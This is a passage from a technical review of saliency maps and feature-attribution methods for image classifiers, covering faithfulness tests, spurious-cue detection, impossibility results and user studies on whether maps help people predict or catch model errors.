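Some of the network's errors came with plausible maps. It classified a snowplow as a pickup, although the map and the box both covered the vehicle. It also classified an English setter as a Dalmatian, and the map highlighted the spots on the dog's face.

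The setter's map is fairly informative because the marked area is small and has one obvious feature. A reader could guess that the network might call other spotted dogs Dalmatians. The snowplow's map is much less useful because the marked area contains the truck's shape, wheels, windows and paint, and a reader can't tell from the map which of these the network relied on.

A deletion test also cannot show which property of a region a model relies on, because it removes all of them together. Suppose one classifier recognizes wolves by the colour of their fur and another by its texture. Covering the fur lowers both outputs, so the same map can get the best possible score for both. But the classifier that uses colour will mislabel a grey husky, while the one that uses texture may not. Insertion has the same limitation, since restoring the fur restores both its colour and its texture.

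To tell whether the model relies on the fur's colour or its texture, the auditor has to change one and keep the other, for example by recolouring the fur. Comparing a blurred fill with a black one gives a rougher indication, because blur removes fine texture but keeps the average colour, while black removes both. If blurring the fur lowers the output as much as blackening it, colour alone is probably not enough for the prediction, although either fill may also lower the output by introducing artefacts.

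Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a method called TCAV to test for a named property, or concept. An auditor who suspects that stripes matter collects pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by the activations they produce in one layer of the network. The vector $v$ perpendicular to the boundary between them represents "striped". For an image $x$ and a class $k$, the sensitivity to the concept is

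$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f_\ell(x)\big) \cdot v$$

where $f_\ell(x)$ is the layer's activations and $h_k$ computes the class score from them. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which $S_k(x)$ is positive. Because it covers a whole class, it is closer to a rule about future pictures than a map of one image is.

Kim and colleagues used TCAV to link a concept to a type of error in a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network often graded mild, grade 1 cases as grade 2, and its TCAV score for aneurysms was relatively high at grade 1, although doctors associate aneurysms with a higher grade. The auditor has to think of a concept before testing it, so a TCAV score for stripes will not reveal that a network relies on grey fur.

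### Cues spread over the whole picture

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a hip-fracture detector that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner can affect contrast and noise everywhere in an X-ray, so a saliency map may have no particular region to mark.

A map may still look specific. As an extreme case, take a model whose output is simply the average brightness of $n$ pixels:

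$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

The gradient is $1/n$ for every pixel, so a gradient map is flat, which would at least make an auditor suspicious. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives $x_i/n$, a faint copy of the X-ray. Bone is bright on an X-ray, so this map highlights the bone, and the auditor could easily conclude that the model relies on the hip.

This map would score well on the deletion test. The model is linear, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives the best possible score with a black fill, as in Picard and colleagues' first proposition. The map is also faithful in that the brightest pixels contributed most to the average. But a model that measures brightness will make different errors from one that relies on the appearance of bone.

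If a model relies on average brightness, an insertion test that starts from a blurred copy of the image produces an almost flat curve. Blurring barely changes the average brightness, so the output is close to its final value before the program restores any pixels. Every map therefore gets nearly the same high score. An auditor who looked at the curve would see that the cue survives blurring, but the area under the curve alone would look like an excellent result.

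### Maps too coarse to separate neighbours

Grad-CAM's 14 by 14 grid divides a 2,000 by 2,000 pixel X-ray into cells about 143 pixels wide. A small hospital tag could fall in the same cell as part of the shoulder, just as a wolf's paws can share a cell with the snow beneath them.

The deletion score is almost unaffected by this lack of detail. Suppose the tag alone accounts for a probability of 0.90, and Grad-CAM correctly ranks its cell first. With a perfect map, the test would remove the tag at once, while with the coarse map it might remove the rest of the cell first. The delay is at most one cell, or 1/196 of the image, so the deletion score can worsen by at most $0.90/196$, or about 0.005. The gap between RISE and LIME in Petsiuk and colleagues' results was about three times as large. But the missing detail determines whether the auditor blames the tag or the shoulder. Covering each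 separately would usually show which one the model relies on, if the auditor has noticed the tag.

### Comparing maps with what people mark

Researchers sometimes compare a medical classifier's maps with outlines that radiologists draw around signs of disease. On chest X-rays, the maps generally match these outlines less well than other radiologists' outlines do, especially when the signs are small or irregular in shape.

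Comparing a saliency map with an outline of the disease measures plausibility, because the outline shows where the disease is, not what the model used. Poor overlap can therefore mean a flawed model or a bad map. Good overlap is also ambiguous, since a method that marks whatever stands out in an image will often mark the disease even if the model didn't use it.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, trained their method to produce maps that resemble human attention, which they measured by tracking people's eyes. For image classifiers, the maps became more plausible but less faithful according to deletion and insertion tests. Comparing the maps only with human attention would have missed this loss of faithfulness.

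Plausibility and faithfulness both improved for object detectors that locate vehicles in street scenes. Ordinary gradient methods had produced maps for these detectors that were generally less faithful than the record of where people looked. A detector may be more likely than a classifier to use the same regions as a person, because its task is to find the object. Human attention can therefore be a useful guide to what a model uses, but this needs to be checked for each kind of model.

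An implausible map can also accompany a correct prediction. In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) show a blurred photograph that a network correctly labelled "Fish" even though its map marked the man in the picture. They trained a new network to produce, from the blurred photograph, the map that an ordinary network gives for the sharp one. People did better at their task with the new maps and found them more truthful.

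Zhang and colleagues call these maps faithful, but they measure faithfulness as similarity to a map that a different network produced for a different image. If the original network used the man as evidence for a fish, its odd map was a valuable warning. The new maps may be accurate for the new network, since training changed how it processes images, but similarity to the old map doesn't establish that.

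### Shortcuts that maps have exposed

Maps have nevertheless helped people find real shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students ten predictions by the wolf classifier, including a husky on snow misclassified as a wolf and a wolf without snow misclassified as a husky. Before seeing LIME's maps, 12 of the students mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using, and 25 did after seeing them.

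In another well-known case, heatmaps showed that a classifier recognized horses partly by a copyright tag in many of the horse pictures. Maps can also show a model's reliance on some hospital markers in chest X-rays, such as a letter in the corner. They are less likely to show reliance on other traces of a hospital, such as its exposure settings.

The snow, the tag and the letter all lie outside the object of interest, and anyone can see them and name them in a single word. Ribeiro and colleagues' students also saw two errors that snow would explain. These cases show that maps can reveal shortcuts under such conditions, but the cases are poor evidence of how often maps do so, because shortcuts that nobody notices don't get published. To measure how often people miss a flaw, researchers have to introduce it themselves.

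### Planted captions and backgrounds

Kim and colleagues wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on them. In one training set every caption named the right object, and in another every caption was a random word. They then tested each network on photographs without captions and, if accuracy stayed high, concluded that the network relied mainly on the picture.

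Fifty people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, read the maps. Each person answered questions about one network, for each of the three classes and two attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. For each question, they looked at four photographs with their maps and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales.

Using the maps, people correctly identified which of the two mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With 300 answers, chance alone could easily produce that two-point difference. People were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one method's maps led to the right answer, the other method's maps did not, so an auditor's conclusion would have depended on which method the auditor used.

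Whether the picture or the caption mattered more is debatable for the network trained with correct captions. Its high accuracy without captions shows that the picture was enough, but it may still have used the caption when there was one. The network trained on random words is a clearer test because its captions carried no information about the class. Even so, people who saw its maps for cabs did not notice that the picture mattered more. The experiment doesn't show whether the maps were wrong or people misread them.

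In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures that showed every bird in front of the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on pictures of the backgrounds alone, so it had clearly learned to use them as a shortcut.

One study compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that marked the whole background and no part of the animal. The similarity measure, SSIM, is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08.

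The result changed when the researchers weighted the ideal map by each method's own map of the background without an animal. All 15 methods then scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98. VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad are among the methods that beat a random ranking in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test. They may concentrate their values on a few background pixels, so their maps would look very different from an evenly filled background. A map can therefore highlight the planted cue without looking the way people expect.

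Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
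| No planted flaw | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious cue | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most testers noticed that the maps for the model with the spurious cue did not highlight the part they expected. They rated this model lower with two of the three methods, but some still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, the median rating was the same with and without the cue. People therefore did not reliably reject the model even when the map marked the cue that the model used.

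The testers did reject the model trained on wrong labels, but mainly because of its predictions. The maps could hardly have helped. In the experiment with birds and dogs, the researchers compared maps of the same training picture from two models, one that had learned the correct label and one that had learned the wrong one. For every method, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99.

### When the auditor does not know the cue

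In the experiments with captions and backgrounds, the researchers knew which cue to look for. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested whether maps help an auditor who doesn't. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a cue to the training pictures of one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

To check that a network $f$ relied on a cue $c$, they added it to pictures that the network had not assigned to the cue's class $j$. The spurious score is the probability that the network then switched to that class:

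$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j} = P\Big[\arg\max f(x \oplus c) = j \;\Big|\; \arg\max f(x) \neq j\Big]$$

where $x \oplus c$ is the picture with the cue added. The study calls a network spurious if its score is above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if its score is below 0.1 for all cues and classes. The researchers then compared maps in three ways:

- For a known cue, they compared the spurious network's map of a picture containing the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue.
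- For an unknown cue, they compared the two networks' maps of a picture without the cue. If the maps are alike, an auditor has no reason to suspect the spurious network.
- For false alarms, they compared the two networks' maps of a picture with the cue. If the maps are alike, an auditor may wrongly suspect the normal network.

The attribution methods could detect the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew about them, but were less effective for the blur. They did not reliably distinguish networks that relied on a cue from normal ones when the cue was unknown. They also produced false alarms, in which normal networks appeared to rely on a cue that was merely present.

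The result for unknown cues is partly due to the choice of pictures. No faithful map can mark a tag that isn't in the picture, and the spurious network may treat an untagged X-ray much as the normal network does. An auditor with held-back data from the same hospital would probably see some tagged X-rays. False alarms would then be the bigger concern. A deletion test is useful here because covering the tag should change the spurious network's output but not the normal network's, apart from any effect of the fill.

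The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told one group about possible spurious cues and gave the other group no hint. Participants saw either SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, the training examples that had most influenced a prediction, or predictions with no explanation. None of the explanations helped the group without a hint detect the cue. In the group with a hint, there was evidence that only TCAV helped, and only for visible cues.

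This seems to contradict the success of the wolf experiment, but the conditions differed. The graduate students saw two revealing errors, and LIME showed them a few cut-out regions, whereas SmoothGrad gives a value to every pixel. Adebayo and colleagues advise that users of attribution maps choose pictures containing the suspected cue and compute the map for the class associated with it. An auditor can follow that advice only after suspecting a particular cue. The auditor can then estimate the errors the cue causes more directly by adding it to new pictures and counting the changed labels, as in the spurious score.

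*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a measure of this ability that works across different types of explanation. A good score would show that the explanations contain useful information, but the 2022 user study suggests that people may not find it without a hint.

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) examines whether faithfulness tests can help users choose a method for finding a planted cue. It applies its own tests, which check whether explanations follow an expected trend, to a model with a known spurious correlation. A smoothed and squared version of Integrated Gradients did better than the original, and the paper concludes that this version is the most promising for finding the cue. That conclusion would support using faithfulness scores to shortlist methods, but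 it provides little evidence about whether an auditor given the better map will recognize an unfamiliar cue.

### A program in place of the auditor

People may miss a flaw because the map contains no sign of it or because they don't notice the sign. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) try to separate these causes in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* with a method called SimEvals. They train a program, or agent, to answer the same question as the people in a study, using the same information. If the agent fails too, that information may contain no sign of the flaw.

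In a version of the 2020 test with dog breeds, an agent had to decide whether a model had learned from wrong labels. An agent given the photographs and saliency maps was right 50–65% of the time, while one given the photographs and the model's predictions was right more than 95% of the time. This fits with the human testers, who also relied on the predictions.

The comparison is limited evidence against saliency maps because wrong labels produce visibly wrong predictions, so anyone who knows dog breeds can spot the problem without a map. Predictions may be much less useful for detecting spurious cues, but Chen and colleagues could not recreate the ones from the 2020 study. The maps may also have contained useful information that the agent failed to use, although changing the agent's design did not help.

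Attributions did better in an experiment on census data. Chen and colleagues trained models to predict income. In some cases they replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing values. The agent had to say whether a model had this flaw. The table shows its accuracy with different numbers of examples per question. SHAP is an attribution method based on Shapley values.

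| Information | 1 example | 10 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63.2% | 84.0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| LIME | 55.2% | 56.9% | 64.5% | 75.9% |
| Predictions only | 57.5% | 57.4% | 58.2% | 67.3% |

A single SHAP attribution was not much use to the agent, but a thousand gave it enough information for a perfect score. When people saw the thousand attributions as scatter plots, they were right 67.4% of the time with SHAP and 48.0% with LIME, compared with 40.7% with predictions only. Each group had only 20 people, but SHAP's advantage over the other two was statistically significant. SHAP therefore helped people, although they still got about a third of the answers wrong.

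An auditor who views saliency maps one at a time is closer to the first column of the table than to the last. Ages are easy to combine in a scatter plot because age has the same position in every census record. Snow appears in a different part of each photograph, so a thousand maps of wolves can't be combined in a simple plot, and the auditor needs a way to group them, such as the clustering in Spectral Relevance Analysis.

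## Predicting failures: what people can and cannot foresee from maps

Suppose an auditor has correctly read from a map that the classifier called an animal a wolf because of the pale ground. In step 4, the auditor applies that finding to photographs that nobody has run through the classifier yet. The map describes only one photograph, so the auditor has to assume that the classifier will treat pale ground the same way in the others.

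### Two models with the same map

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that this assumption can fail completely. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for a reference. It is linear if the map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. The theorem also assumes that the auditor can't rule out a moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, an auditor who uses the attributions to infer the model's behaviour may do no better than guessing.

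A case with one feature shows why. Let $s$ be the brightness of the ground, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let two models give the probability of "Wolf" as

$$f_A(s) = s, \qquad f_B(s) = \min(3s,\; 1.2 - s)$$

The photograph in view has a brightness of 0.6, and the reference is black.

| Brightness of the ground | 0 (reference) | 0.4 | 0.6 (photograph in view) | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
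| Model B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Because there is only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at $f(0.6) - f(0) = 0.6$ for both models. A deletion test with a black fill can't distinguish them either, because both outputs drop from 0.6 to 0. But if the label is "Wolf" whenever the output exceeds 0.5, only model A mislabels a husky on ground of brightness 0.8, and only model B mislabels one on ground of brightness 0.4.

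Because the auditor sees the same map for both models, the probability $p$ of predicting "Wolf" for the brighter ground is also the same. The auditor is therefore right with probability $p$ for model A and $1 - p$ for model B, which averages one half, the same as tossing a coin. The problem remains with more features. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, Integrated Gradients and SHAP with a fixed reference use only each function's values at the input and the reference, so the functions can vary freely elsewhere without changing the map.

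The theorem does not cover plain gradients because they are not complete. At a brightness of 0.6, the gradient is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, so its sign distinguishes them, although Simonyan and colleagues' maps drop the sign. Grad-CAM, RISE and LIME are not complete in general either, but that doesn't make them safe for forecasting. RISE, for example, uses the model's outputs on masked copies of one photograph, and two models can give the same outputs on all of those copies but different outputs on the next photograph.

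The theorem concerns the worst case, and perhaps few trained classifiers respond to brightness as model B does, with an output that first rises and then falls. An auditor who knows that the output never falls as the ground gets brighter can rule out model B and predict that a husky on whiter snow will also get the label "Wolf", but the auditor can't learn this from the map. The map can still answer some narrower questions despite the theorem. For example, the attribution of 0.6 is exactly how far the output would fall if the ground were black.

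More maps would also help, because a photograph with a brightness of 0.8 has an attribution of 0.8 for model A and 0.4 for model B. In this example, though, the auditor could have learned the same thing from the outputs alone. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise argue that, once the auditor has defined the task, running the model many times can work better than attribution. Experiments are needed to find out whether maps of real networks help people forecast failures.

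### Catching errors or just expecting more of them

*ConSim* (2025) describes the usual experiment on simulatability. In a learning phase, participants see inputs with the model's outputs, and some groups also see explanations. They then predict the model's outputs on new inputs, and their score is the share they get right. This tests the second of the auditor's three tasks, predicting an output. The *ConSim* framework is for concept-based explanations and lets a language model replace the human participant. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that studies with people are hard to scale, but warns that language models can bypass the explanations. A language model's success is therefore weak evidence that a person would learn anything from a map.

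Ratings are easier to collect, but they don't measure performance on any of the three tasks. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. A student who trusts every output will give high trust ratings even when the outputs are wrong.

Accuracy can mislead as well. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 outputs are wrong, and a person flags the ones that look like errors. Without maps, the person flags 4 of the 20 errors and 8 of the 80 correct outputs. With maps, the person flags 8 of the errors and 24 of the correct outputs.

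| | Errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Accuracy | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without maps | 4 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 76% | 0.44 |
| With maps | 8 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 64% | 0.27 |

The person catches twice as many errors with maps, which sounds like success. But a flag now means less, because only a quarter of the flagged outputs are wrong, compared with a third before. The last column gives $d'$ (d-prime), a measure of how well someone tells two kinds of cases apart:

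$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of errors that the person flags, $F$ is the share of correct outputs that the person flags, and $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. If the maps had only made the person more suspicious, $d'$ would have stayed at 0.44, and the person would have raised about 20 false alarms while catching 8 errors. The person actually raised 24, so the maps made them slightly worse at telling errors from correct outputs.

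More suspicion may still be worthwhile if missing an error is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, since the person caught four more errors but raised 16 more false alarms. But telling people to be more careful might have the same effect without any maps. A person who never flags anything gets 80% accuracy here, so a study needs to report results for errors and correct outputs separately.

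### Forecasts from maps of other images

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, came closest to replicating an auditor's forecast. They asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in a new photograph. For each of 14 such photographs, participants could study 12 similar ones from the training set. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these, missed it in three and reported an animal that wasn't there in three. Half the participants also saw maps of these 12 examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, but nobody saw a map of the new photograph.

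People with maps predicted the output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without maps (p = 0.045). Seeing the network's scores for the examples made no significant difference. The maps did not change how confident people were.

The new photographs included six correct detections, four misses and four false detections, so the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14. The participants had no way of knowing this, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 71.4%, which is higher than 60.7%.

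People did worst at predicting the network's errors. Across all groups, their predictions were right for 79.4% of the correct detections, 46.9% of the false detections and 36.7% of the misses. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that accuracy on misclassified images stayed below chance even with maps, at 49.2% for false detections and 43.8% for misses.

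These figures also offer some support for maps. If the last two percentages describe the half of the participants who had maps, as the wording suggests, the other half must have been right on about 45% of false detections and 30% of misses. Both halves must have been right on about 79% of correct detections. Maps would then have improved predictions only when the network was wrong, without the extra false alarms that a general rise in suspicion would bring. However, Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design can't support conclusions about separate types of outcome, because they did not fully balance the order of the tasks and included no photographs in which the network correctly reported no animal.

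Participants also had to name features they thought the network was sensitive to. With maps, 83.9% of the features they named were ones a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline, compared with 54.6% without maps. The maps clearly influenced which features people thought mattered to the network, but people's forecasts improved much less.

Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest several reasons. A map of a horse may highlight its legs without showing how far the score would drop if the legs were hidden, or whether the legs matter less when the tail is visible. The next horse also stands at a different angle and distance. Maps of missed animals highlight very little, so they don't show what the network needed but failed to find. People with maps also mentioned colour and background less often for horses, so if poor lighting caused an error, the maps may have drawn attention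 away from the cause.

The experiment covered two animals, one network and one attribution method. The researchers also chose new photographs with middling scores, because pilot participants found low-scoring ones almost unpredictable and high-scoring ones easy. The result therefore provides little evidence about the network's most confident errors.

### Predicting the output for the image in view

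People tend to assume that a classifier will agree with them. Yang, Vong and colleagues call this belief projection in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021). In their main experiment, 631 people looked at photographs and guessed which of two categories, such as "barn" or "flagpole", a ResNet-50 had chosen for each. When shown no explanation, they guessed correctly 85.3% of the time when the network was right, but only 32.5% of the time when it was wrong. The gap was wider for familiar categories, where people were more sure of the answer themselves.

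Participants saw saliency maps, example photographs from each category, or both. Bayesian Teaching selects explanations by how much they should help a simulated learner predict the network's output. Applied to pixels, it produces the same maps as RISE. Those who saw maps were shown the map of the photograph they were asked about, so they were predicting an output, but with more help than an auditor would have before running the model.

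Maps improved participants' predictions when the network was wrong and worsened them when it was right. Yang and colleagues report that maps changed the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of a correct prediction by +0.43 for the network's errors and by −0.56 for its correct outputs. There were only two categories, so a participant who mispredicted a correct output expected an error. Maps therefore raised the log-odds of expecting an error by 0.43 when the network was wrong and by 0.56 when it was right.

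This looks more like a general increase in suspicion than the better error detection Yang and colleagues describe. With maps, people expected more errors whether or not the network had made one, and the difference between the two effects is small compared with their uncertainty. There is some evidence that maps are more useful in familiar categories. As familiarity increased, maps raised people's expectation of an error somewhat more for actual errors than for correct outputs. This fits the researchers' explanation that someone must know what a barn looks like to notice that a map highlights the wrong part of it.

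The study gives percentages for a group that saw both maps and helpful examples, so these percentages can't isolate the effect of the maps.

| | Network correct | Network wrong | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| Maps and helpful examples | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

Overall accuracy rose because the experiment contained twice as many errors as correct outputs. If the network had been wrong only 20% of the time, the explanations would have lowered the same people's accuracy from 74.7% to 71.9%. At the same hit and false-alarm rates, the explanations improve accuracy only if more than about 36% of the outputs are wrong. The value of $d'$ hardly changed, from about 0.60 to 0.65, so most of the benefit came from people becoming more suspicious of a set of outputs that contained unusually many errors.

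Researchers can keep suspicion out of the measurement by telling participants that every output is wrong. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) did this and asked people to guess which incorrect label a classifier had chosen. Some participants saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the region that most raises the class score. They guessed less accurately than participants who saw no heatmaps. Greater suspicion can't explain this, since everyone already knew that the classifier was wrong. But participants saw all three heatmaps together, so the result doesn't show whether a particular one lowered accuracy or whether seeing three at once was confusing.

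In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants also predict an AI's output, but from time series plots instead of photographs. They make 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without it, with a heatmap over each plot. Unlike participants in Yang and colleagues' experiment, they can use the feedback to learn how the highlighted parts relate to the output. The AI is simulated, so the researchers know which time points each classification depends on. An auditor of a real network doesn't know this and has to rely on the map being right.

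### Judging a label on the screen

An auditor who can already see the model's label has a different task, which is to decide whether the label is wrong. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 lay users and a ResNet-34. Half of the users judged labels for ImageNet photographs, and the other half judged labels for photographs of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the network's label and confidence score, along with a definition and three typical pictures of the labelled class. Each user then had one of five kinds of help:

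- the confidence score alone
- a Grad-CAM map
- an Extremal Perturbation map
- a map from a program that finds the most eye-catching object without using the classifier at all
- the three training images of the labelled class that were most similar to the photograph, according to the classifier

The table gives results for ordinary photographs, half of which the network labelled correctly. It shows the percentage of correct labels that users accepted, the percentage of wrong labels that they rejected, and the $d'$ calculated from the two.

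| Help | ImageNet: right accepted | ImageNet: wrong rejected | ImageNet: $d'$ | Dogs: right accepted | Dogs: wrong rejected | Dogs: $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 85.6 | 60.8 | 1.34 | 75.1 | 41.7 | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1 | 59.4 | 1.47 | 77.9 | 39.5 | 0.50 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7 | 60.3 | 1.37 | 79.0 | 32.5 | 0.35 |
| Model-blind map | 83.8 | 60.4 | 1.25 | 71.2 | 46.2 | 0.46 |
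| Similar training images | 89.3 | 63.3 | 1.58 | 79.6 | 33.0 | 0.39 |

Neither attribution method helped users reject more wrong labels. On dog images, Extremal Perturbation made users more trusting. They accepted more correct labels but rejected only 32.5% of the wrong ones, compared with 41.7% for users who had only the confidence score. Yang and colleagues' maps instead made people more suspicious.

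The difference may come from whether people were shown a label. Yang and colleagues' participants had to guess the network's output, so an odd map could suggest that the network had classified the image differently than they would. Nguyen and colleagues' users already had a label, and a heatmap over the dog seems to support any breed. The heatmaps often marked the main object whether or not the label was right, and on dogs they tended to mark a broad region of the body instead of a detail that separates two breeds.

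The model-blind map is a useful control because it contains no information about the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues also included adversarial images, which they had altered slightly to make the network fail. Across all the ImageNet images, users were right 72.1% of the time with the model-blind map, 72.6% with Grad-CAM, 73.9% with Extremal Perturbation and 72.4% with confidence alone. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three heatmaps. Users who saw similar training images were right 76.1% of the time, significantly more often than with Grad-CAM or the model-blind map. On dogs, both Extremal Perturbation and the similar training images made users significantly less accurate than confidence alone.

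Maps look better when the results are weighted to reflect the normal mix of ImageNet photographs. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that a simple rule, accepting every label with a confidence of at least 0.55, would be right 80.8% of the time. People with only the confidence score would reach 84.8%, and people with a heatmap up to 88.8%. Most ImageNet labels are correct and have high confidence scores, and users with Grad-CAM accepted 98.0% of such labels, compared with 92.2% of users with confidence alone. Grad-CAM therefore helped mainly by stopping people from rejecting correct labels. This benefits someone who works alongside the classifier but does little for an auditor looking for errors.

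On the normal mix of dog photographs, a similar confidence rule was right 81.1% of the time and beat people shown any of the heatmaps. Most people didn't know enough about dog breeds to correct the network. Only people shown similar training images did better, at 82.9%.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated part of the ImageNet experiment with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar training images were right 76.7%. Familiarity with the method evidently doesn't guarantee good results, but the groups are too small to show much more, and no group of experts had only the confidence score.

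The researchers then checked whether maps that locate the object well lead to better decisions. They used three common scores that compare a map with a box a person has drawn around the object. These scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between the scores and users' accuracy was between 0.15 and 0.22. In the other cases it was between −0.12 and 0.07. Noise may partly explain these weak correlations, since only about two users judged each image with each kind of map, which makes the accuracy for a single image very uncertain. The comparison also included only correctly labelled images, so it doesn't show whether a well-placed map helps people spot errors.

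### Warnings at a new hospital

A person may overlook a useful sign in a map. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used a program instead of human readers to check whether the maps contain such a sign. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The program's task was again to judge whether the model's output for each image was wrong.

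They measured how plausible each map was by how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

If 60% of the attribution falls in a region that covers 40% of the image, $E$ is 1.5. A map that spreads its values evenly gets 1.

The table shows how well each signal separated the convolutional network's correct reports of disease from its false ones. Each value in the middle columns is the probability that a randomly chosen correct report gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. Like $d'$, this measure doesn't improve just because someone becomes more suspicious. Confidence is the distance between the network's output and the threshold for reporting a disease.

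| Test site | Grad-CAM plausibility alone | Confidence alone | Change from adding plausibility to a confidence-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

The confidence-based detector also checked whether the network gave similar outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image. Chapagai and colleagues set the detector up at the training hospital, where errors were slightly more likely when maps were more concentrated, after accounting for confidence. The detector therefore treated concentrated maps as a sign of error. It got worse in Hanoi, where those maps instead suggested that a prediction was correct. An auditor who learned at one hospital what a suspicious map looks like could make the same mistake at another.

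The shift may have more to do with the mix of diseases than with how the network treats any one disease. For individual diseases, plausibility was close to chance both at the training hospital and in Hanoi. Adjusting the detector with labelled X-rays from each new hospital did not clearly improve results for reported diseases, but it helped find some diseases the network had missed.

Chapagai and colleagues explain why Grad-CAM adds so little in this kind of network. Before negative values are set to zero, the map's values add up to the class score minus a constant, apart from a scaling factor, so the map shows how the evidence behind the score is spread over the image. When the network assigns high confidence to a disease that isn't there, that evidence is strong and usually lies in the chest, just as it does for a correct prediction. LIME and SHAP did not give a reliable warning either.

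A radiologist might do better than this program, because a radiologist could notice when a map marks the wrong lung. The program counts such a map as plausible because the chest region includes both lungs and the heart. The researchers tested only this one summary of a map and suggest that others, such as disagreement between attribution methods, might work differently. Any other summary should be compared with confidence, which needs no map and was more reliable at every site in their study.

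### When maps have helped people

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies from 52 publications on saliency maps for images. Maps sometimes improved performance, but studies often found no effect or even harm. Müller separates tasks that focus on the AI, such as predicting its outputs or detecting its biases, from tasks that focus on the image, such as classifying it with the AI's help. Benefits were more common when the task focused on the AI.

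In these AI-focused tasks, maps usually helped only when the AI was wrong, whereas in image-focused tasks they usually helped only when it was right. The experiments with ResNet-50 and ResNet-34 fit this pattern if judging a label counts as an image-focused task, since Yang and colleagues' maps helped on errors and Grad-CAM helped people accept correct labels.

A change in how readily people suspect errors could produce both halves of this pattern. People who expect more errors do better when the AI is wrong and worse when it is right, and people who expect fewer errors do the reverse. A benefit found only for wrong outputs, or only for correct ones, is therefore not enough to show that maps help people tell the two apart. To show that, a study has to report how often people with and without maps suspect an error, both when the AI is wrong and when it is right.

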